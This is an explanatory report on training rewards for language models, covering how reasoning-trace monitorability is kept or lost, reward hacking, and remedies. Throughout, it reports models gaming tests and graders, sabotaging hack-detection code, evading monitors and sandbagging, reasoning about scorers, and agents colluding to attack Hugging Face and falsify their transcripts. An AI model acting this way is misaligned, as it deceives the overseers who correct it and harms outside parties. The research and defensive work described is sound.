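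OpenAI's 2024 method, deliberative alignment, trains a model on the content of traces but does not use the traces to compute the reward. OpenAI first gives a model a prompt and the relevant written safety policies. The model writes a trace that works out how the policies apply, and then a response. A grader with access to the policies filters these examples for quality. OpenAI then removes the policies from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining traces and responses, so that it learns to recall the policies and reason about them.

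In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the grader again has the policies, but it sees only the prompt and the final response. OpenAI hides the trace from the grader to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

Supervised fine-tuning copies a fixed set of traces rather than trying out variations and reinforcing the ones that get past a judge, so a model has less opportunity to discover that it can break a policy and still write a compliant trace. But the method also shapes what traces look like, and Baker and colleagues warn that it could introduce less monitorable traces that reinforcement learning later strengthens. A model that has imitated thousands of traces that always follow the policy might write such traces by habit, whatever it does next.

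### Accidental grading in 2026

A policy of keeping reasoning traces away from graders only works if the training software implements it. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their software had not done so.

According to Redwood Research, a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without being noticed. A separate error had already exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's traces were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear to its staff whether they should avoid this.

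Redwood argues that the large error would have been easy to find by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% contained a trace, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.02%. The same inspection would have had only about a 1% chance of catching an error that affected 0.01% of episodes. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that alters the trace, leaves the rest of the output alone and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on traces in its case for the models' safety, so protecting them had not been a priority.

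The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to detect graders that read traces, scanned its past training runs and found some. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the outputs in at least part of the training. OpenAI shared its analysis with Redwood Research before publication, and Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses it.

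OpenAI offered several pieces of evidence that the error did little harm. Graders with and without access to the trace agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected, though it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Finally, experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces didn't substantially change the properties OpenAI measured, even though all but one affected more samples than the error had in any released model.

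Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect.

Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader lowered the reward only for those, or about 1 in 67,000 of all outputs. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, which seems to be a mistake.) Comparing the graders would not reveal this. The model could learn to leave out such statements without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its monitorability score wouldn't change either. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they consider this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

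The comparison of graders also does not rule out a weak general effect. If access to the trace changed the verdict 1% of the time, it would have influenced 0.015% of the training. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, that share would be 1.5 billion tokens, which is more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on damage to traces has used. Nobody knows how much pressure it takes to suppress a rare kind of statement, and it may be less than it takes to change the properties that OpenAI tested.

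Redwood estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that training suppressed statements about misaligned goals or similar concerns. Even then, a monitor would probably detect a harmful action if the model had to plan it in writing, but developers would lose early evidence that the model had such goals. Redwood also warns that spillover and fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs may do more damage than this small amount of accidental grading.

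### How far models can control their traces

A model can only fool a monitor deliberately if it can control what its reasoning trace says. OpenAI and academic researchers built a test of this ability called CoT-Control, which pairs more than 13,000 benchmark problems with instructions about the trace, such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lowercase. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports success rates between 0.1% and 15.4% for 13 reasoning models. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

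Larger open models had somewhat more control over their reasoning traces, and longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's control by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that models' ability to control their traces was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time. It added that writing in lowercase only stands in for hiding a harmful plan, and that a model with poor control over its trace can still become hard to monitor for other reasons. The same post refers to OpenAI's ongoing commitment not to directly optimise the traces of its frontier models.

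GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, weakened this reassurance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its trace than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gave a figure of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on traces of 10,000 characters. The trade publication Forkast reports 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. These figures may come from different test conditions, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

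Astra was harder to monitor even when nobody asked it to evade monitoring. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes its description of the drop as "substantial". When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

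None of this shows that rewards caused the decline. According to press reports, Astra uses a looped architecture, which runs the same layers repeatedly and can do more computation without writing it down. Forkast blames this design for the less legible traces. But several experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) said the design hadn't necessarily made Astra harder to monitor, and worried more that other companies would copy and extend it. If OpenAI kept its commitment to keep graders away from traces while training Astra, that was not enough to preserve monitorability.

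### Rewards that keep traces informative

Several groups have therefore tried to train for monitorability directly. The obvious approach is to reward a model for disclosing what influenced its answer. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), each training prompt contains a cue meant to push the model towards a particular answer. One judge reads only the final answer and checks whether it matches the one the cue suggests. Another reads only the reasoning trace and checks whether it cites the cue and commits to that answer. The reward is 4 if both checks pass, -2 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

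With this reward, a model that gives in to the influence scores lower if it doesn't say so. But the reward also encourages giving in, because a model that ignores the influence earns 0, less than one that gives in and admits it. The developer also has to know about the influence beforehand, which is rarely possible with an unexpected reward hack.

Yan and Hewitt avoid that requirement by using the training run to work out what is being rewarded. They collect outputs that earned different rewards at different stages and ask a language model to describe what seems to earn a higher reward. They test several descriptions by adding each to the prompt of an untrained model, and keep the one that raises its reward most. They include this description in the prompt during training, and the model learns to discuss it in its trace. On the programming task, the model wrote in one trace that it needed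 to produce a buggy solution. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The method exposes a faulty reward but doesn't correct it, so it helps most if someone reads the traces and repairs the environment.

Anwar and colleagues use a reward that needs no labels or description. It measures how much the trace helps to predict the response. For each prompt $x$, GRPO already samples a group of $n$ traces $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each with its own response. The reward compares the probability of response $y_i$ after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces in the group:

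$$r_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)$$

They then divide this by the length of the response. Suppose a group has four traces, and a response has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the reward before division is $\log(0.8/0.275)=1.07$. If the response is equally likely after all four traces, the reward is 0. A model that always writes plausible working and then answers -50 would earn almost nothing, because its working doesn't help predict the answer.

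On its own, this reward could favour a private code, in which harmless phrases come to signal particular responses. A model could also copy its response into the trace in advance, though the researchers did not see this happen. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits how far training can change the probability of a response after a given trace, which makes it harder to give old phrases new meanings. The method also focuses on the least informative traces in each group.

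They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while fooling a monitor. The further training used no tests and no monitor.

| Model | Cheating outputs | Genuine solutions | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informative traces rewarded, no limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
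| Informative traces rewarded, with limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of outputs to about 17%. Better detection accounts for less than half of that drop. If the model had kept cheating 86.3% of the time and the monitor had caught 37.4% of it, undetected cheating would still have been 54%. The rest came from the model cheating less, although the reward had no term for cheating. A likely reason is that in the original model, honest reasoning already went with honest solutions, so training could make traces more informative by returning the model to that behaviour.

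The method also restored some of the monitorability lost to length penalties. In their earlier study, Anwar and colleagues raised the length-penalized model's monitorability from 0.80 to 0.90, close to the original model's 0.92. The median trace grew from 256 tokens to 598, which is still a third shorter than the original but undoes about half of the reduction in length.

Anwar and colleagues got less predictable results when they looked for reasoning that a model might be leaving out. They trained Qwen3-32B on prompts with clues that it was being tested, and counted how often its traces mentioned being tested. The share of traces that did so rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with the strongest limit on changes to the model's responses, but fell to 7.2% with the weakest. They leave open whether the increase reflects thoughts that the model previously left unwritten or a change in its behaviour.

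## How models game each kind of reward and how to detect it

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways the designer did not want. A policy can do this without planning to, because training reinforces whatever features the judge overrates, such as length or a confident tone. The features a policy exploits depend on what the judge can see and what it tends to miss.

### Over-optimising a learned reward model

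Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the basic pattern for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments at every point in a run were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then trained policies against those smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

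The curve has a simple shape. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gain in gold reward under reinforcement learning is roughly

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gains are as follows.

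| KL divergence from the start | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 0.79 |

A run that stopped at a divergence of 64 would produce a worse policy than one that stopped at 4, although its training reward would be higher. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. The experiment is limited because the gold reward came from another network, and people may disagree with the training reward in ways that a larger model of the same kind does not.

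### Length, flattery and persuasion

Length is the best-studied feature that reward models overrate. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that longer responses accounted for much of the reward that policies gained in RLHF. Running PPO with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the fine-tuned starting model. Language models judged that improvement, and they also tend to favour long answers, so length may have inflated the evaluation scores as well as the rewards.

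Sycophancy comes from the same source, because people often prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users found it too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy and released the update anyway.

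The trial with users failed as a safeguard because, like the reward, it measured how much people liked the responses. If people like being flattered, a flattering model will do well on both.

RLHF can also make errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. RLHF made people approve of the answers more often, but it did not make the answers more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programming problems. On the questions, the models had learned to select or invent evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. On the programming problems, their code became harder to read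 and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. People with a full day to judge each answer might have caught more errors, but raters on a real project also work quickly.

### Exact checks that stop short of the goal

Models can hack verifiable rewards, though developers sometimes say they can't. The developers are partly right, since flattery doesn't work on a test suite and the same program gets the same result throughout training. But the reward depends only on whether the program passes the tests, and the designer wanted a program that does the job. If some other way to pass is easier to find, a model can earn the reward without writing that program.

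METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, documented such routes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. It found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the code that measured its speed. The scorer worked as written and recorded a very fast solution. When METR asked o3 afterward whether such behaviour followed the user's intentions, it answered no in all ten attempts, so ignorance of the goal does not explain the hack. METR evaluated a finished model, but Baker and colleagues saw similar shortcuts spread to nearly every coding environment during training.

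This kind of hacking is different from accidental checker errors, such as a mistake in the answer key. METR's scorer had no bug in its comparison, but it ran where the model could access it, so better parsing would not have helped.

The claim is closest to true for formal proofs of a fixed statement, where a model can pass only by proving the theorem. Unit tests leave far more room to pass without solving the problem.

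### Graders that reward empty text

A grader that reads the whole response can still prefer one that answers nothing. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues replied to every prompt with the same fixed text, which answered none of the questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with another model's, the text won 86.5% of comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length. The researchers had searched for text that would confuse the grader, so the result shows that such text exists, but not that a policy would find it.

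*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings of the kind that usually precede a solution. The judge model accepted these openings even though it was given the reference answer. Several other judges accepted similar openings and even single punctuation marks. The team almost eliminated the error by adding such empty answers, labeled as wrong, to a judge's training data.

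Most gaming of graders is less blatant. The medical policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote long answers full of relevant points and became worse at the main decision. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes OpenAI cofounder John Schulman's distinction between automated checks, which a model can hack outright, and rubric graders, which it can only flatter or massage. The fixed text that won 86.5% of comparisons shows that the distinction isn't absolute, but it is still useful in practice because a hacked test usually leaves evidence in the code, while an answer that flatters a rubric may not contain any one sentence that could be called a cheat.

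### What hacking does to other behaviour

A model that special-cases a unit test wastes its user's time, but the more serious worry is that learning to do so changes how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The team continued a model's pretraining on documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments known to be vulnerable to reward hacking, taken from Anthropic's production runs.

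At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its scores worsened on every measure of misalignment the team used, though nothing in training had rewarded the misaligned behaviours. When it worked on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts then made it behave well in chat-like tests but left it misaligned on some agentic tasks. The documents helped the model find these hacks, so the study doesn't show how quickly a model would discover them by itself.

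In a later experiment at Anthropic, Qi and colleagues found a narrower effect after deliberately training a version of Claude Opus in the most hackable environments they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten, the resulting model attacked outside systems in a simulation of the Hugging Face incident described below. Before this training, the model never launched unauthorised attacks, which points to reward hacking as the cause. When no scoring was involved, the trained model did no worse than the regular model on ethical questions and refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it became willing to help once the prompt made clear that a grader would score the answer.

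Both results show that hacking can lead to serious misbehaviour outside the training tasks. They differ on whether this happens only when the model has a score to pursue. A model that misbehaves only in pursuit of a score is safer in ordinary conversation but harder to test, since an auditor who asks about its values in a setting without a score will find nothing wrong. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

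### Models that reason about the scorer

To pursue a score across different tasks, a model needs some idea of how the scoring works. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models think about scoring more as reinforcement learning proceeds. It studied part of o3's training, before any safety training, and looked for metagaming, its term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. In one test, the model had been told not to use code, and it considered whether anyone would see that it had used code.

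Metagaming increased on both capability and alignment tests. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning can't explain the whole increase, because metagaming also grew in a test where the traces stayed about the same length. The increase also didn't depend on frequent cheating, since OpenAI saw very little successful reward hacking in training over the same period. OpenAI also found no sign of the broad misalignment that Anthropic had reported.

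Later alignment training barely reduced metagaming in one test, from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In another, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model in the second test stopped thinking about the scorer or just stopped writing those thoughts down.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring what a model does. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a scorer that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise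 to a supervisor.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, scorer believed to reward completion | Broke the promise, scorer believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the scorer rewarded completion. After reading that the scorer rewarded honesty, it kept its promises much more often, and an evaluation run under those conditions would have rated it highly honest.

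The pattern also appeared on trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. On average across 14 coding tests, the model chose the scorer's preference over that of users or developers more often as training went on, though the trend varied by test. When the documents set users against developers, with no scorer involved, the result changed little. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, training on reward hacks raised the average shift towards the scorer's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so their results do not describe the o3 model that OpenAI released.

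### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation called ExploitGym. In ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular vulnerability in a program to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and why. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

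Many of these agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours they worked out how the evaluation generated its flags, so they could produce the right string for any task without breaking into anything. That would have been enough to pass a check that only compared flags. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool this nonexistent check.

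That search led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was a stronger motive than stealing answer keys. The agents also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained some small falsification.

This was an evaluation, and the investigators did not study what in the models' training had produced the behaviour. But the incident shows how far a model may go for a score when it has no honest way to earn one. It also shows that making a scorer stricter, or letting models believe it is strict, can redirect their effort towards the scorer itself. Designers therefore have to keep the scorer out of the models' reach as well as make it accurate.

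### Measuring which traits training spreads

Most explanations of why hacking spreads to other behaviour are stories told after the fact. In 2026, two groups tried to put the question in numbers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Give every output a score $s$ for some trait, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. Let $\omega$ be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait is then

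$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$$

Suppose that half of a policy's outputs are correct, and that one training step multiplies the probability of correct outputs by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8. If 60% of the correct outputs and 40% of the wrong ones agree with the user, then 50% of all outputs agree before the step. Afterward, the share is $0.5\times1.2\times0.6+0.5\times0.8\times0.4=0.52$, or 52%. The reward didn't measure agreement, but agreement rose because it was more common among the outputs that training reinforced.

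Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, which the check always judged accurately. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation closely matched this change. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is better than a guess, so a weak model could earn more reward by following it.

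*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and the team checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The aim is to find and remove the pressure that spreads a misaligned trait, because suppressing the trait afterward leaves the pressure in place.

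Both approaches require someone to name the trait first. A developer can track how often a model agrees with users or tries to find the scoring code, but a trait that nobody thought to score will spread unnoticed.

### Signs that a policy is hacking

The clearest sign of reward gaming is a training reward that rises while an independent measure falls. That measure has to come from a different kind of judge than the one that produces the training reward. Verma reports a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps as accuracy declined. He recommends looking first at the separate components of the reward and at the policy's behaviour.

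The evaluation also has to use enough samples. In another of Verma's experiments, an evaluation on 36 samples ranked the models differently from one on 500. If the true accuracy is 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500, so the smaller test would often miss a real decline of 5 points.

Sudden changes in response length are easy to monitor. A collapse to a few tokens suggests that the judge is accepting empty answers, as in Zhao and colleagues' run. Growth is harder to interpret. It may mean that a reward model favours long responses, but R1-Zero's traces also grew as it got better at mathematics. The algorithm can also cause growth. The original form of GRPO divides each output's update by its length, so each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one. Dr. GRPO removes this bias. If only the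 wrong answers are getting longer, this bias is worth checking for before concluding that the reward is at fault.

Unusual agreement among samples is another sign of gaming. Reinforcement learning normally makes a policy's outputs less varied, so agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of gaming. Agreement on wrong answers, or the same answer to unrelated questions, is suspicious. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025) describes training that rewarded each answer for matching the policy's own majority answer. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training the policy learned to produce matching answers regardless of the question, and performance collapsed while the reward stayed high.

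Developers can also test models on tasks that have no honest solution, where any pass must be a hack and no human needs to judge it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong and colleagues, 2025) builds such tasks by changing unit tests so that they contradict the instructions. Anthropic has added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. Reading traces can reveal hacks too, within the limits described in the previous section. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints reasoned about the scorer in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy its criteria in 39% to 42%, so some of these actions came without any stated reasoning about the scorer.

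### Remedies and the evidence for them

Fixing the check is the most direct remedy, because it removes the reward for hacking. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from models reduced cheating to nearly zero, but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, where reading the tests is a legitimate way to understand the problem. Letting models read but not change the tests preserved more of their performance on ordinary tasks but left other ways of cheating open. Designers can close only the gaps they know about. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that reward misaligned behaviour, but it expects reducing reward hacking to get harder as models advance.

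In Gao and colleagues' experiments with learned reward models, adding a KL penalty as a defence against gaming did not improve the gold reward that a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. It only slowed the policy down, much like stopping early, although they caution that this may depend on the settings. Early stopping works well if the developer has a trusted measure that shows when the policy's actual performance peaks, but it might be better to use that measure to improve the training reward.

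Another approach is to combine several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. One such rule uses the lowest score, so if three models give a response 2.0, 1.8 and -0.5, the reward is -0.5. Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), found that such rules nearly eliminated over-optimisation when choosing the best of many responses, and in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced hacking, but the policy still exploited errors that every member shared. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

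Retraining the reward model on new comparisons can correct a shared error if raters notice it in the new outputs. Meta's Llama 2 team collected new comparisons throughout the project because a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on outputs from a new policy. New comparisons don't correct errors that raters miss, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that a policy trained on raters' approval will produce more of these errors.

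Penalising detected hacks can teach the policy to hack undetected, as Baker and colleagues found with their monitor. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that confines updates from flagged outputs to a designated set of extra parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Flagged hacks still earn their reward, so training gives the policy no incentive to evade the monitor. Deleting the parameters could also prevent hacks that the monitor missed. The team has tried this only on small models with simple monitors.

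Inoculation prompting changes the training instructions to limit the effect of reward hacking on a model's wider behaviour, but it doesn't stop the hacking. Anthropic's November 2025 study added one line to the instructions saying that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns that it is a system that breaks rules, while one that cheats with permission doesn't. The result is good evidence that what an action means to the model affects how the behaviour generalises. But Højmark and colleagues call the technique a partial remedy and cite later work in which undesirable generalisation remained.

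Telling a trained model not to hack is less reliable. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of hacking on impossible tasks.

| Model and task | Without the instruction | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

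The instruction helped in three cases out of four, and in the remaining one the model hacked more often.

Training on good behaviour may also reduce hacking. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness into its usual reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's own tests, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which included tests of sycophancy and reward hacking, and training on health conversations alone improved its results on hacking tests.

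Current models differ widely in how often they hack. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report from December 2026, gives results from the testing company Gray Swan on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. This range suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how often their models hack in known kinds of test. A low rate is weaker evidence about tasks that a model doesn't classify as tests, because a model that optimizes for the scorer's approval would tend to avoid hacking when it predicts that the scorer is checking for hacks.

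## Combining several rewards in one training pipeline

A general-purpose assistant has to solve equations and write condolence letters, and no single reward covers both. Developers therefore train one model on automatic checks for some prompts and on learned judgments of quality for others. They have to decide whether to apply these rewards in turn or together, and how to improve on one without losing too much on another. DeepSeek-R1 is a useful case because DeepSeek-AI published test scores for every stage of its training.

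### The four stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on automatic checks alone. The model was strong at mathematics, but its output was hard to read and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. The team used it as a source of training data for R1, but started both of R1's fine-tuning stages from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base.

The first stage was a small round of fine-tuning called a cold start. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each of a few thousand problems, and the team kept the readable ones with correct answers. Annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more to match, and people checked the results. The motive was mainly commercial, since users prefer traces that read like first-person thinking. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

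The second stage was reinforcement learning with R1-Zero's rule-based rewards, plus the reward for keeping the trace in one language.

In the third stage, the team fine-tuned the base model again, on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems. The model from the second stage wrote several solutions to each, and the team kept only correct ones without mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and many came from the data for DeepSeek-V3. This stage combines different standards of quality without weighing one score against another, because the team uses the checks to select solutions for the dataset, and the model then imitates those solutions alongside good examples of writing.

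The last stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Reasoning prompts kept their rule-based rewards throughout, but the team added general prompts, scored by learned rewards, only for the final 400 steps. It had found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking, with the helpfulness score rising while results on Codeforces programming problems fell. The team also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, from 1 to 0.7 because the higher setting produced incoherent text at this stage.

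### DeepSeek's two learned rewards

The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, which DeepSeek-V3 ranked in place of people. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order to reduce the effect of position bias. The team averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference. The team also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset, which made length less useful as a shortcut. Dropping the close pairs gives cleaner labels, but it leaves the reward model with few examples of the fine distinctions that GRPO needs when it compares many responses from the same policy.

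The safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It scores each response separately, so it can mark every response in a group as unsafe, whereas a preference score only ranks them. The helpfulness model evaluates only the final summary, but the safety model also evaluates the reasoning trace. It can therefore catch harmful material in the trace, but as described earlier, this may teach the policy to omit such material from the trace.

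*DeepSeek-R1* gives the total reward in the last stage as a sum:

$$r=r_{\mathrm{reasoning}}+r_{\mathrm{general}}+r_{\mathrm{language}}$$

In practice, a mathematics prompt gets no helpfulness score and a request for a poem gets no correctness score. Each general prompt gets either a helpfulness score or a safety score. The formula therefore never trades correctness against helpfulness within one output. The drawback is that a refusal can get the maximum score on a safety prompt even if a careful answer would have been better. Only the helpfulness prompts discourage the policy from refusing too often.

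### What each stage changed

ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a language model to compare chat responses with another model's, and IF-Eval tests precise instructions.

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After rule-based RL | After 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
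| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |

The last stage raised the two chat scores by 25.5 and 16.7 points, but AIME by only 1.7. DeepSeek-AI calls the gains in code and mathematics marginal, and explains that most of the reasoning training had already happened in earlier stages. The AIME result fits that description, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, its largest gain in any stage.

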